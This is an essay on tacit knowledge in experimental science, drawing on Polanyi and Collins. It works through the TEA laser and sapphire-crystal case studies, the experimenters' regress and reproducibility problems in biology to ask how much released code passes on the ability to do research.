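# Tacit knowledge and the limits of sharing code for reproducing experimental research

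## What is tacit knowledge, and what counts as passing on the ability to do research?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or skill that people pass on through personal contact and that nobody has put, or can put, into words, diagrams or code. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that others can use without meeting the person it came from. Experimental science depends on both. A published paper should in principle let a stranger repeat the work, but strangers often fail, and one common reason is that the original team knew things it never wrote down. When the experiment is itself a computer program, an obvious remedy is to release the program with the paper. How much this helps depends on what kind of knowledge the paper left out.

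The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a face they know from a million others but cannot say how they do it. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that the remark leaves open whether some knowledge can never be put into words, or whether all of it can, but not all at the same time.

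### Collins's two classifications

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades watching physicists try to copy one another's lasers and crystal measurements, gave the idea a form that suits the laboratory. For Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, tacit knowledge is whatever scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not conveyed, or could not convey, by formula, diagram or verbal instruction. If one team cannot get an experiment to work from another team's paper, and then can after a stay in the other team's laboratory, something tacit probably crossed over during the visit. (Probably, because there are duller explanations, such as clumsy hands or the wrong equipment.)

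Collins listed five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on. Suppose a baker publishes a recipe and it fails in other people's kitchens. Concealed knowledge is what the baker holds back on purpose or has no room to print, such as a second, longer rise. Mismatched salience means that the two sides pay attention to different things. The baker never mentions cold water because everyone in her kitchen uses it, and the reader does not know to ask. Ostensive knowledge is what pointing or touching conveys and words do not, like the feel of dough that has been kneaded enough. Unrecognized knowledge covers habits that matter without anyone noticing. Perhaps yeast in the baker's old wooden trough helps the dough rise, and an apprentice who copies the habit of using it gets good bread too, though neither knows that the trough matters. Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge is ability that people have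 with no access to how they do it, such as native speakers' ability to form acceptable sentences.

Collins calls the fifth kind the most philosophically contentious. Reductionists expect the physics and chemistry of the body and brain to explain every human ability one day. The fifth kind would then turn out to be unrecognized knowledge that science had not yet explained. Others think that language is irreducibly social and that no account of the brain will capture it. Collins argues that people who study experiments don't need to settle this. As long as science keeps developing, there will be new experiments that nobody fully understands yet, and people will pass on parts of the skill without words.

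Difficult procedures still become routine, and he describes four ways this happens. Talk and visits make obvious what was not obvious before. Better science turns a habit into a stated requirement. Contact can spread a skill through a whole community while it stays tacit, much as people pick up a dialect. Finally, somebody can package the experiment in a mechanical, "turnkey" form that works without the skill.

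Released code most closely resembles the turnkey package, which is a reason for some caution. A turnkey instrument gives its owner readings but does not teach the owner to design the next instrument. Similarly, a stranger who can run a program with one command may be unable to change it.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins classified tacit knowledge again, this time by what stands in the way of writing it down. Relational tacit knowledge could be spelled out with some effort, but someone is keeping it secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge sits in a practised body. Cyclists, for example, balance without being able to say how, although a scientist might work it out for them. Collective tacit knowledge comes only from belonging to a community. Amidon (2022), in *Troubling the Tacit*, relays Collins's example of driving, where changing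 gear is much the same skill in every country but the skill of dealing with traffic varies.

Stephen Henry, a physician who reviewed the book for the journal of the Polanyi Society in 2011, gives the example of a clinic's step-by-step procedure for diagnosing a rash. Using the procedure depends on two judgments that its steps leave out. The patient must find the rash troublesome enough to see a doctor (a threshold that varies between cultures), and the doctor must be able to tell a rash from a bruise or a burn to pick the right procedure. A data-analysis program likewise depends on a user who knows which data are fit to put into it.

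Of the five kinds of tacit knowledge, Amidon lists four (concealed, ostensive, mismatched and unrecognized) under relational knowledge, one of the three kinds. The fifth seems to split between the other two, with bodily skills going to the somatic kind and fluency in a language to the collective. The fit is rough, but it suggests that much of what stops one laboratory from copying another is knowledge that somebody could write down. Collins came to a similar view of his own fieldwork. Replying to Henry and another reviewer in the Polanyi Society journal, he wrote that his earlier work had conflated the three kinds, and that a lot of what the laser builders had learned from one another was relational.

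He also explained why it took him so long to notice. All three kinds feel the same to the learner, and they mostly occur together. Until someone makes the relational part explicit, the learner can get any of them only through contact with someone who has the knowledge. In one of his examples, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still pass takes collective knowledge. So a failed attempt to repeat an experiment is not enough to tell which kind of knowledge was missing.

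Computing involves less somatic tacit knowledge than laboratory work because it depends less on manual skill. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), which is about AI agents that rebuild published work, uses "somatic" more broadly to cover practitioners' experience and intuition. Fuller disclosure should help pass on the relational part. Releasing files looks least promising for the collective part, which scientists use to make some of the most consequential decisions in research. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) cites an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by using collective tacit knowledge, which forms in conversation within small, closed groups of experts. Collins claims that nobody can at present foresee how to make this kind of knowledge explicit, but that some genius may change that tomorrow.

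### Explicit for whom?

Thornton's main objection is to Collins's test for what is explicit. Collins counted knowledge as explicit if "strings" can transfer it, rather than if people can put it into words. He used "strings" to mean any bits of matter that carry a pattern, such as ink on a page, sound waves in air, or marks that the sea leaves on a beach. Strings can transfer knowledge in four ways: elaboration, transformation, mechanization and scientific explanation.

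The trouble shows in the case of the bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright. A rider who tips by an angle α while travelling at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius r follows

r ∝ v² / α

No human rides by working this out, but a robot with much faster reactions might, and Collins concluded that this aspect of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton finds it very odd that what a robot can do should change what kind of knowledge a cyclist has. He calls this "action at a distance" and finds it again in Collins's treatment of typing. A skilled typist knows without looking where the keys are, a beginner has to search for them, and an automatic typing machine knows nothing. An account of knowledge ought to distinguish these cases, but Collins focuses on the task they share. Thornton thinks Collins has described tasks and processes in the world rather than anyone's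 knowledge of them. He adds that since nearly everything physical is a string, and ordinary cause and effect counts as one string transforming another, it is hard to see what could remain tacit.

I think Thornton is right at least that whether a task has an explicit description is a separate matter from whether a given person knows how to do it.

Collins had already partly conceded this in the Polanyi Society exchange, two years before Thornton's paper. He admitted that he wanted to treat knowledge as a kind of stuff while also holding that only humans know anything, and that he had not reconciled the two views. He also proposed that to know something is to know how to do something. By that definition, a formula that no rider can use adds nothing to what riders know, which is close to Thornton's point.

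The same gap appears whenever a laboratory releases code. Suppose a program drops every record with a missing date before it analyses the rest. The step is now explicit in Collins's sense, because a machine carries it out, but a student who runs the program may not know the step exists, let alone why someone put it there. For code, it is therefore useful to follow the recommendation in *Collins's taxonomy of tacit knowledge* (Zwart, 2013) that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit should always say for whom and when, and which of the four senses of "explicit" they mean.

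It also weakens an objection in Taber's (2013) *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, which calls the relational kind an interloper. Taber argues that if one person knows something and does not tell another, the first has explicit knowledge and the second is simply ignorant, so neither has tacit knowledge. This seems fair for secrets, but less so for the baker's trough, where neither party knows that there is anything to tell. Whatever it is called, relational knowledge is the kind that a fuller release is most likely to supply.

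The idea of collective tacit knowledge has critics too. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) traces Collins's argument to an old confusion between logical claims of necessity and factual claims about groups, and proposes a social account of understanding that doesn't require a group to possess knowledge collectively. This philosophical dispute changes little for a newcomer to a field, who has to learn from other people on either view.

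### Repeating a result and building on it

Fields use the terms for repeating research inconsistently, and some swap the meanings of "reproduction" and "replication", so the terms need defining. Suppose a team reports that a new training method raises an image classifier's accuracy from 71 to 74 per cent.

Reproduction means getting the published result again from the authors' own code and data, as when a stranger runs the team's program on the team's images and also gets 74. Reimplementation means writing the program again from the published description, without the authors' code. Replication means repeating the experiment with new data or new apparatus, for instance on a new set of photographs. Extension means using the method on a question its authors did not answer, such as whether it also helps with recordings of speech.

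Success means something different in each case. A reproduction shows that the package is complete enough to work, but it also reproduces any bugs in the code. A reimplementation tests both the paper and the reader's prior knowledge. A replication provides evidence on whether the finding holds beyond the original data. Extension is the most demanding for the receiver, who has to decide what to change and has no published number to aim for.

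### Two ladders and a test

Two separate scales help in comparing attempts to share research. One is a ladder of what the original team can hand over:

1. The paper.
2. The code.
3. The data that the code ran on.
4. The computing environment, meaning the operating system, software libraries and hardware that the code expects.
5. Logs and failed runs, which record what the team tried and how often it did not work.
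6. People, through visits, hiring or long collaboration.

Teams do not always climb it in order, and some publish their data but not their code, but more of the unwritten knowledge tends to come across towards the top. Code includes details the team never thought to mention, because a program has to contain every step the machine performs. However, it is a poor guide to which steps matter. A setting of 0.1 looks the same whether 0.2 would have worked equally well or ruined the experiment. Failed runs can show the difference, if the team kept them. A colleague can explain it in person, and can also bring up things the receiver did not know to ask about.

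The other ladder concerns what the receiver can then do:

1. Run the program to the end without errors.
2. Get the same number as the paper.
3. Rebuild the method without the authors' code.
4. Extend it to a new question.
5. Originate, that is, come up with methods and questions of one's own in the same line of work.

The second, third and fourth rungs correspond to reproduction, reimplementation and extension. Replication doesn't belong on a single rung, since someone can do it by feeding new data to the original program with very little understanding of it, or by rebuilding the whole apparatus from scratch. A high position on one ladder also doesn't guarantee a high position on the other. Outsiders might still only be able to run the program after a team has handed over everything except its own members. An experienced rival might extend the method after reading only the paper.

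Research capability, which a transfer is meant to pass on, begins at the fourth rung of this second ladder. A receiver has it if they can do new and sound work without the originators. The work must be new to rule out copying. It must be sound because a program will usually return some number for a new question, and the receiver has to judge whether that number means anything. The receiver must work without the originators because, while they are still available to rescue the work, nobody can tell whose knowledge it depends on. In the sapphire case, Collins reports that a Glasgow physicist eventually repeated the Moscow measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, which meets the condition of independence, though the measurement was not new.

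The test alone can't show whether the shared material caused the result, and this weakness affects most of the evidence on shared code. A receiver who passes may already have had the ability, and one who fails may have lacked money or machines rather than know-how. To credit the shared material, researchers need to know how similar receivers do without it.

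## Why could laboratories not copy a laser or a crystal measurement from written instructions?

Around 1970, several laboratories tried to build the same new laser. Some had only written accounts, while others also had help from people who had already built one, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much personal contact helps. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found nobody who had succeeded from written accounts alone. His later study of sapphire crystals describes a similar difficulty with a measurement that physicists in Moscow could make but physicists in the West could not for years. In both cases, some of the missing knowledge could not have been written down at the time, but a surprising amount could have been.

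### A laser that either worked or did not

A gas laser passes electricity through a gas, which then gives out an intense beam, in this case of infrared light. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power from such lasers by raising the gas pressure, but at higher pressures the electricity tends to jump across in a single bright arc, like lightning, instead of spreading evenly. At the start of 1970 nobody had announced a gas laser of this type that worked above about half an atmosphere. Then a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin", announced one that ran at full atmospheric pressure. It used pulses of electricity too short for an arc to build up, and it sent them across the laser rather than along it, which kept the voltage manageable. People soon shortened its full name, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, to "TEA laser".

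The laser was small enough for several to fit in one room, and it cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and for instruments that any laser laboratory already had. Someone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. A second version, which prepared the gas with a small discharge before the main pulse, might take several weeks because of the machining. Lack of money or equipment is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

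In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. One was a government defence laboratory he calls "Grimbledon", another belonged to a different part of government, and five were university departments. He found them by asking each laboratory who else was working on the laser. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, which turned up three laboratories. He found four by going through applications for research grants and one by looking for papers that cited the original articles. All of these were already on his list. He interviewed members of each laboratory at length and looked at their apparatus. Later he did the same at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

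Other sociologists at the time mapped the spread of scientific knowledge by counting citations or by surveying scientists about whom they had been in touch with. Collins thought these methods would miss tacit knowledge, since people can't report where they learned something they don't know they know. With the laser, he could test whether scientists had the knowledge without relying on anyone's memory. A working laser's beam could make a lump of concrete smoke, he told Jomisko (2013) in *Harry's Code*.

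Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited and telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or one of their people had spent time there. Collins diagrammed twelve main transfers of know-how, four of which involved somebody moving for a longer period, on a fellowship, a student placement or a period of work. The other eight did not, so a long apprenticeship was not always necessary.

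Contact did not guarantee success either. After a visit, laboratories often built a laser that failed and had to visit or telephone again. One British group, which entered the field too late to be included in the sample, built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. It did not work, they could not see why, and they gave up. Even experienced builders had trouble. One scientist told Collins that laboratories didn't normally demonstrate their big lasers because they worked perhaps one day in five.

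Collins's later account of the laser study is neater than his original one. In an interview that Fetz and Collins published in 2018 as *Cracking the Crystal in STS*, Collins calls it "a very clean result", in which everyone with a working laser had spent time with others who had one. The 1974 paper has the same basic finding, but it also includes telephone calls, repeated failures and an unexplained dud.

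A footnote in the paper reports two scientists' accounts of failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" of the laser but had never built one. Every laboratory that successfully passed on the skill had a working laser of its own. If visits had helped only by passing on facts, a well-informed go-between should have been almost as useful as a builder. Collins concluded that the knowledge could not be separated from the person who carried it. Two anecdotes can't establish this, and the go-betweens may have lacked a fact or two without realising it. Even so, like readers of an article, they would have had no way to tell that anything was missing.

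### What the written instructions left out

One reason is that the scientists who wrote the early articles did not intend them as instructions. Collins thought the articles served little purpose beyond claiming priority. Some of his interviewees said that following them would have done more harm than good, and one complained of "pseudo publications", which look like full scientific articles although their authors have kept something back. A member of Origin said openly that what you publish always shows that you have done it, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

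Collins described the literature more kindly in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) than he had in 1974, saying that the journals had contained "very good information" about how to build the laser. If the articles were good and readers still failed, then part of the skill was hard to write down. If the authors left out details on purpose, the failures mostly show that incomplete articles are hard to follow, and fuller ones might have worked. The 1974 version is closer to the events and quotes the people involved, so it probably deserves more weight, at least for the early articles.

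Other gaps were unintentional. The best known concerns inductance, the tendency of a circuit to resist sudden changes in current. Longer wires have more of it, and a TEA laser needs its pulse to arrive very fast. As Collins explained to Physics Today, anyone who had visited a working laser would build an awkward metal frame to hold a large capacitor (the part that stores the charge) close to the top electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram, which shows how the parts connect but not how far apart they are, would naturally put such a heavy object on the bench. The wire to the electrode was then too long, and the laser did not work.

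In the paper, a spokesman at Origin recalled that the success of another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone then considered insignificant. He noticed this only because of his earlier experience. So even source laboratories that were hiding nothing could miss what made a laser work.

Early builders who copied the frame got short wires without knowing that short wires mattered. Thornton asks in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* why this should count as knowledge, since nobody seems to have known anything about the wire and the useful feature came with the object they copied. It's a fair objection. Copying was enough for the first laser, but a builder who did not know why the frame was there might well leave it out of the next design to save trouble.

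Nobody could have written complete instructions at that stage, because nobody fully understood the laser. The second version came about by accident. Its developers added a row of wires to make the electric field less even, and the discharge improved, but for a different reason than they expected. One scientist told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how such lasers worked.

The instructions for the electrodes were explicit, but more exact than they needed to be. One source laboratory supplied the equations for an ideal curved shape (the "Rogowski profile") and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. The receivers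 needed to know how much the exactness mattered. Collins estimated that they could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by working with another laboratory.

### Competitors who answered only what they were asked

The laboratory that filed its electrodes was also in Britain, so a telephone call would have been enough. But apart from Grimbledon, which helped nearly everyone, the British laboratories hardly cooperated. Ignorance of each other's work does not seem to fully explain this. Six laboratories make fifteen possible pairs, and in eight of those pairs the two had not heard of each other's work on the laser. However, when Collins told them about each other during his interviews, they made no new contacts. Later he deliberately passed on news of useful progress from one laboratory to another, and they still did not get in touch.

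Some laboratories kept secrets from the visitors they let in. Nearly everyone told Collins at first that people were free to look around whenever they liked, and no one reported that another laboratory had flatly refused a visit. But some hosts showed visitors only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question and volunteered nothing, which works well because a visitor who does not know what matters can't ask about it. One scientist said he had always told the truth and nothing but the truth, "but not the whole truth". Collins got people to admit this only by pressing them on technical details, which he could do because he had learned a good deal about lasers by then. It also helped that he was not a rival. One laboratory showed him apparatus it had kept from a visiting physicist.

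He put most of this down to competition. Sometimes it was direct, as when one university was refused a grant because its project was too similar to another's. More often it was a vague worry that a larger laboratory would take an idea and develop it first. Grimbledon was far enough ahead, and had enough resources, not to worry about British universities, so it could be generous, although it became harder to reach as enquiries increased.

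Knowing someone at the source laboratory also helped. Eleven of the twelve links in the diagram involved more than information about the laser. Six grew out of earlier exchanges about other equipment, and nearly every laboratory said it preferred to help people who had something to offer in return. One North American link arose because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of somebody in another department of the source laboratory. The only link that began with only a letter looked very fragile at first but grew stronger when students went to work at the source.

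A rule requiring every laboratory to publish its full designs would have solved much of this problem. The universities would have learned about the filed electrodes even if they were not on speaking terms. The rule would have helped less with the inductance, because the drawings would have shown the frame but not its purpose.

### How much the laser study can bear

Collins chose the laser because it suited his argument, and he acknowledged that the field was "probably untypically suitable". It was new, so hardly anyone had learned the necessary skills as a student, when people tend to absorb them without noticing. The work was also experimental, so much of the tacit knowledge was embodied in objects that he could see. Theoretical scientists tend to say that they get most of their information from formal publications. Collins suspected that they were merely less aware of their other sources,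 but he had no direct evidence.

He also accepted that a laboratory might build the laser without any contact, by reinventing it. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin with the second version.

In another footnote, Collins himself pointed out a more serious gap. After the early articles, an unusually detailed one appeared in a journal of scientific instruments, with scale drawings, photographs, coordinates, manufacturers' part numbers and even instructions for making a tool to cut the electrodes. An American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from it. The laboratory first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and as a result of the call decided to use graphite instead of aluminium and have another workshop do the machining. Collins did not yet know the outcome, which he said "should be interesting". Two Canadian firms that had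 bought the right to make the laser received engineers' drawings, but they also got continuing advice from the inventors.

So the study has no completed case in which someone worked from a thorough description with no one to ask. This limits what we can conclude from it about code, since a released program is much more like the detailed article than the early ones. The laboratories also chose whether to seek contact, and those that did may have been more determined, or better at building lasers, than those that relied on reading.

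In the interview with Fetz and Collins, Collins explains that he had never heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote the first version of his paper. He thought of building a laser as something like learning a language. A referee, Mike Mulkay, remarked that Collins was describing Polanyi's idea, so Collins added it to the text and the title. He now thinks this was partly a mistake, because Polanyi was more concerned with personal understanding and instinct than with what people learn by joining a group.

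Whether findings from physics in the 1970s apply to other fields is still unsettled. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, compared those findings with how psychologists repeat each other's studies today. The psychologists also had to consider what should count as the same experiment and how far it depended on skill, judgment and feeling, in a field with much less apparatus to build.

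### The sapphire measurement

The second case is a better guide to the details of what visitors learn, because Collins went through the lessons one by one. It concerns the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. Q measures how slowly an object stops vibrating after someone sets it ringing, as a good bell rings for longer than a cracked one. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the time it takes to fall to half its starting amplitude is

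t½ = (ln 2 / π) × Q / f ≈ 0.22 × Q / f

The crystals in this case vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, a vibration halves in about 37 minutes if Q is 4 × 10⁸ (400 million), and in less than two minutes if Q is 2 × 10⁷. Collins's paper mentions ringdown times of tens of years, apparently because he took Q itself for a number of seconds. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors because it would reduce noise.

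For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Qs in sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried to match this, but according to Collins, nobody outside Moscow measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, an eighth of the Russian figure, until the summer of 1999. Collins says only that the Western attempts lasted "some years", so they may not have spanned the full twenty.

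To make the measurement, physicists hang a sapphire cylinder, between 5 and 10 centimetres long, in a single loop of thread or wire and clamp the ends of the loop above it. They put it in a vacuum chamber, set it ringing with an electric field, switch the field off, and use a laser to track the vibration as it dies away. Energy can leak out almost anywhere in this setup. The thread may start to vibrate in sympathy with the crystal, rub against it, or slip in the clamp. Friction inside the thread and any air left in the chamber also drain energy. Each leak makes the crystal look worse than it is, so most of the skill lies in finding and stopping the leaks.

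After a series of failures, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998. Soon afterwards one of the Russians, whom Collins calls "Checkhov", spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that was supposed to be capable of a high Q, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks with twenty different suspensions but never got above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him about it, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said.

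An ordinary mistake about a specimen, unrelated to tacit knowledge, wasted three weeks. The Glasgow group kept going because they had come to trust the Russians after watching them work.

Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a further week they measured a Q of over 10⁸, the first in the West. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America. The Russians, whose early work on sapphire was for cruise missile guidance systems, had let people think they might have special crystals developed for military purposes. Since American sapphire worked too, Western laboratories had probably been missing the technique rather than the material.

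### What the Glasgow group learned

Most of the lessons were small changes in how to set up a run.

| Part of the experiment | Glasgow's earlier practice | What Checkhov did | Kind of knowledge, according to Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Pumped for about two and a half hours before each measurement | Pumped for about half as long and saved the best vacuum for final runs | Concealed or mismatched salience |
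| Length of suspension | Similar to the length planned for full-size detectors | As short as possible | Concealed or mismatched salience |
| Clamp | Followed a known principle | Kept making tiny adjustments | Ostensive |
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk for most runs | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized |
| Grease | Apiezon, a laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from his own skin | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized |

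The first two changes made each run quicker. A poorer vacuum was good enough to show whether a set-up was promising, and a short thread is less likely to vibrate at the same frequency as the crystal, so fewer set-ups were wasted. Neither change would have been hard to describe. But the Russians had no particular reason to mention them, because a report does not normally include the vacuum used in trial runs, and the Glasgow group had no reason to ask.

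Choosing the thread took more experience. The Russians knew from trial and error that other kinds of silk gave lower Qs. Tungsten wire could give a higher Q than silk, perhaps by a factor of two, but it needed just the right degree of polish and was then very difficult to clamp properly. The leader of the Glasgow group, whom Collins calls "Donald", thought the clamping was difficult because tungsten is hard, whereas silk gives a little in the clamp. So it made sense to use silk for most of the work and save tungsten for a final measurement.

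The amount of grease turned out to be critical in one of Checkhov's methods. The experimenter greased a thick Italian thread with lard, wiped it, and hung the crystal in it so that the thread left a faint ring of grease on the crystal. He then hung the crystal in a loop of fine silk that sat in the ring. Too little grease made the thread stick and slip, and too much made the crystal wobble. After a run that Collins watched gave a slightly disappointing Q, the experimenter said that the band of grease had looked a bit thin to him, but he could not say how much would have been right.

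The other method was to draw the silk across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear. The Glasgow group used the ear and found that only some people had suitable skin. They began to record switches from "George-grease" back to "Fred-grease" in their notebook.

The grease from the Russian's nose is the detail everyone remembers. *A little knowledge*, a 2014 editorial in Nature, presents it as the solution, as if the Western physicists had tried one lubricant after another until they found out about it. In Collins's account, skin grease and lard were interchangeable, and greasing was only one of several things that changed at about the same time, including the crystal. Nobody went back and tested the changes one at a time, so it is impossible to say how much the grease contributed.

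Some of the lessons were already in print. Braginsky and two colleagues wrote in a book, published in English in 1985, that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. The book also had a diagram of a crystal on a very short suspension, but Collins points out that a reader could easily take it as a rough sketch. The Glasgow group had reason to take this information literally only after watching Checkhov.

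Donald thought the most important lesson was patience. In the past, if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, his group would have been tempted to accept it as the true value. Checkhov would make tiny changes for days before he believed such a figure. Collins treats patience as knowing how difficult the measurement is, and thinks authors could convey much of this by reporting how many attempts they needed. He does not assign it to any of his five kinds of tacit knowledge.

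By Collins's classification, a longer report could easily have covered the vacuum and the suspension. The right amount of grease, the polishing of the tungsten and the care needed with the clamp were harder to describe, though even these might have been described with more work. Somebody could have weighed the thread before and after greasing it, for instance, but there was little reason to do so before anyone knew that the amount mattered so much. Collins found no sign of the fifth kind, uncognized knowledge, because both groups already shared the same broad scientific language.

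A capable laboratory can sometimes succeed without contact, though it may take longer. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire. An American group had apparently measured high Qs in glass by an entirely different method.

### Which route does released code follow?

Both procedures became easier with time, and together they illustrate all four of Collins's routes to routine. Visits made it obvious to the Glasgow group that a short thread saved time. With better understanding of the laser, builders could include the inductance of its circuit in the instructions. The skill of judging the right amount of grease remained tacit but spread from person to person, first to Glasgow and then to Stanford with the physicist who repeated the measurement there. The last route is the turnkey package. The Canadian firms were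 soon selling finished TEA lasers, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. Collins thought the sapphire measurement was also moving toward a turnkey package.

Released code is closest to the turnkey package, but it has two advantages over a bought laser. First, copies of a program are identical, whereas the British group with the dud laser could not find out how it differed from the original. Second, the user can open a program, change one setting and run it again. Laser builders learned that banister rail would do because somebody tried it, and an outsider with the code can learn in much the same way which settings need care. Released code would then partly follow the second route too, in which unexplained habits become stated requirements.

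How well trial and error works with shared code depends on how much time and money each attempt takes. Changing a setting in a small program may take a minute, but if every run needs weeks on expensive machines, an outsider is hardly better off than someone machining electrodes for a laser. Trial and error also requires recognising a good result. TEA laser builders could tell that their laser worked because its beam could make concrete smoke, but people who change a data-analysis program rarely have such a clear sign that the result is right.

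## How can missing know-how be told apart from a result that was never true?

When a second team fails to reproduce a published result, the team may lack some of the original team's know-how, the result may have been wrong, or it may hold only for the original materials or people. In each case, the team sees only an experiment that doesn't work. People who tried to build the TEA laser did not have this problem, because everyone agreed that such lasers existed and could tell when one worked. Builders whose laser did nothing therefore knew that the fault was in their own laser.

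### The experimenters' regress

Collins met the harder case when he went to America to compare the laser builders with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. He told Jomisko that at one point he thought his study was a failure, because he could not say which detectors worked. To do that he needed to know whether a working detector should be detecting anything, and it soon occurred to him that the physicists did not know that either.

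Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland had built the first detector of gravitational radiation, a large aluminium bar hung in a vacuum, with crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of lecture slides on Collins's book *Changing Order* (1985), describes what followed. In 1969 Weber reported about seven peaks a day. This seemed far too many, since a universe that gave off so much radiation would soon burn itself up. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and people who thought he was wrong also criticised five of them.

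Collins called this difficulty the experimenters' regress. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, but they can only tell whether a detector is good by checking that it gives the right answer, which depends on whether the waves are there. Collins (2018) explains in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that this circle requires two conditions. The experiment must depend on tacit skill, so that its outcome is the only reliable sign that someone did it properly, and the correct outcome must be in dispute. The laser met only the first condition. The sapphire measurement came closer to meeting both, but faults in the set-up nearly always make a crystal look worse, so a high reading was good evidence of a competent experiment.

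The physicists Collins interviewed gave many reasons for trusting one gravitational-wave experiment over another, including the experimenter's personality and nationality and the size and prestige of the university. The dispute ended after one critic published an especially forceful paper, which made the accumulated negative results count. A member of the critic's group said that an ordinary report of finding nothing "would have just sunk without trace". Collins concluded that no scientific criteria could have settled the matter. Feiten points out that this doesn't follow, since scientists may use gossip even when they have better criteria.

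Some of Weber's critics fed electrostatic pulses into their gravitational-wave detectors to test how well the detectors picked them up, and they eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. Their detectors seemed at least as sensitive as his. Collins objected that this kind of calibration assumes that a pulse affects the detector's bar in the same way as a gravitational wave. One physicist challenged that assumption, because a pulse pushes on one end of the bar while a wave acts on all of it, and tried to calibrate with a small rotating bar instead. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied to Collins that calibration is a reasonable way to validate results independently of how physicists interpret them, according to *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017).

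Franklin's answer seems good enough for most practical purposes. A doubter can always say that the test signal differs from the real one, but then has to say how, and others can investigate the claimed difference.

The regress can also end. By 1975 most physicists accepted that Weber was wrong, and they rejected about half a dozen later claims too. In September 2015 a far more sensitive kind of detector, with arms four kilometres long, detected a signal that physicists accepted. Collins says physicists can now judge whether a gravitational-wave experiment was competent from its outcome, much as the laser builders could.

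### The case for patience

Few published results are as disputed as Weber's, but a milder form of the problem is common in biology. Mina Bissell (2013), a breast cancer researcher in California, warned in *The risks of the replication drive* against plans to pay outside companies to check published findings. Members of her own laboratory often needed months, and sometimes a year, to repeat its earlier experiments, even when they could ask the original authors for help. Outsiders rarely have that much time or money. If they give up after six months and declare the work irreproducible, other scientists may drop a promising line of research, and the original team may lose its funding and reputation.

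Bissell advised anyone who could not repeat an experiment to contact the authors and, if that failed, to visit their laboratory or invite one of them over. The company Amgen had confirmed only 11 per cent of the important cancer papers it checked, and she thought the figure might have been much higher if such companies had sent people to the original laboratories.

One of her examples shows why a visit may not be enough. Colleagues at the biotech company Genentech could not reproduce the structure of her cell colonies, although they had worked in her laboratory and knew the method well. By exchanging cells and gels, the two groups traced the problem to the cells, which had come from an outside cell bank and seemed to have changed over time. More practice would not have revealed this, because the problem was not a lack of skill.

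In another case, her laboratory and a group in Boston both broke down breast tissue into single cells and sorted the cells by type with a machine that detects fluorescent labels. They used the same tissue and the same protocol, but their results did not match. David Crotty, a former biologist who writes for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, reports that they spent a year checking every step before they found the cause, which was that they stirred the tissue at different speeds while it was breaking down. One reader commented that the groups found this only by working side by side, and that comparing their written protocols had not helped. In Collins's terms, this looks like unrecognized knowledge, since neither group knew that the stirring mattered.

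In all of these cases, the researchers found the hidden difference, which limits what we can conclude from them. A team that spends a year looking for such a difference and finds none has much less to write about, so its case is less likely to appear here.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology provides a less selective record. Between 2013 and 2020, its members tried to repeat experiments from 53 prominent papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues report in *Reproducibility in Cancer Biology* that they selected 193 experiments and could not write a complete protocol for any of them without asking the original authors for details. Even the better descriptions left out things like catalogue numbers and cell density. The worst omitted the number of cells injected into each mouse or the days on which the researchers took measurements.

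Most of this is relational knowledge. When asked for it, authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments, but for 32 per cent they were no help at all or never replied. Even fairly helpful authors sometimes answered questions about a procedure by saying it was standard, which is little use to a laboratory with a different standard.

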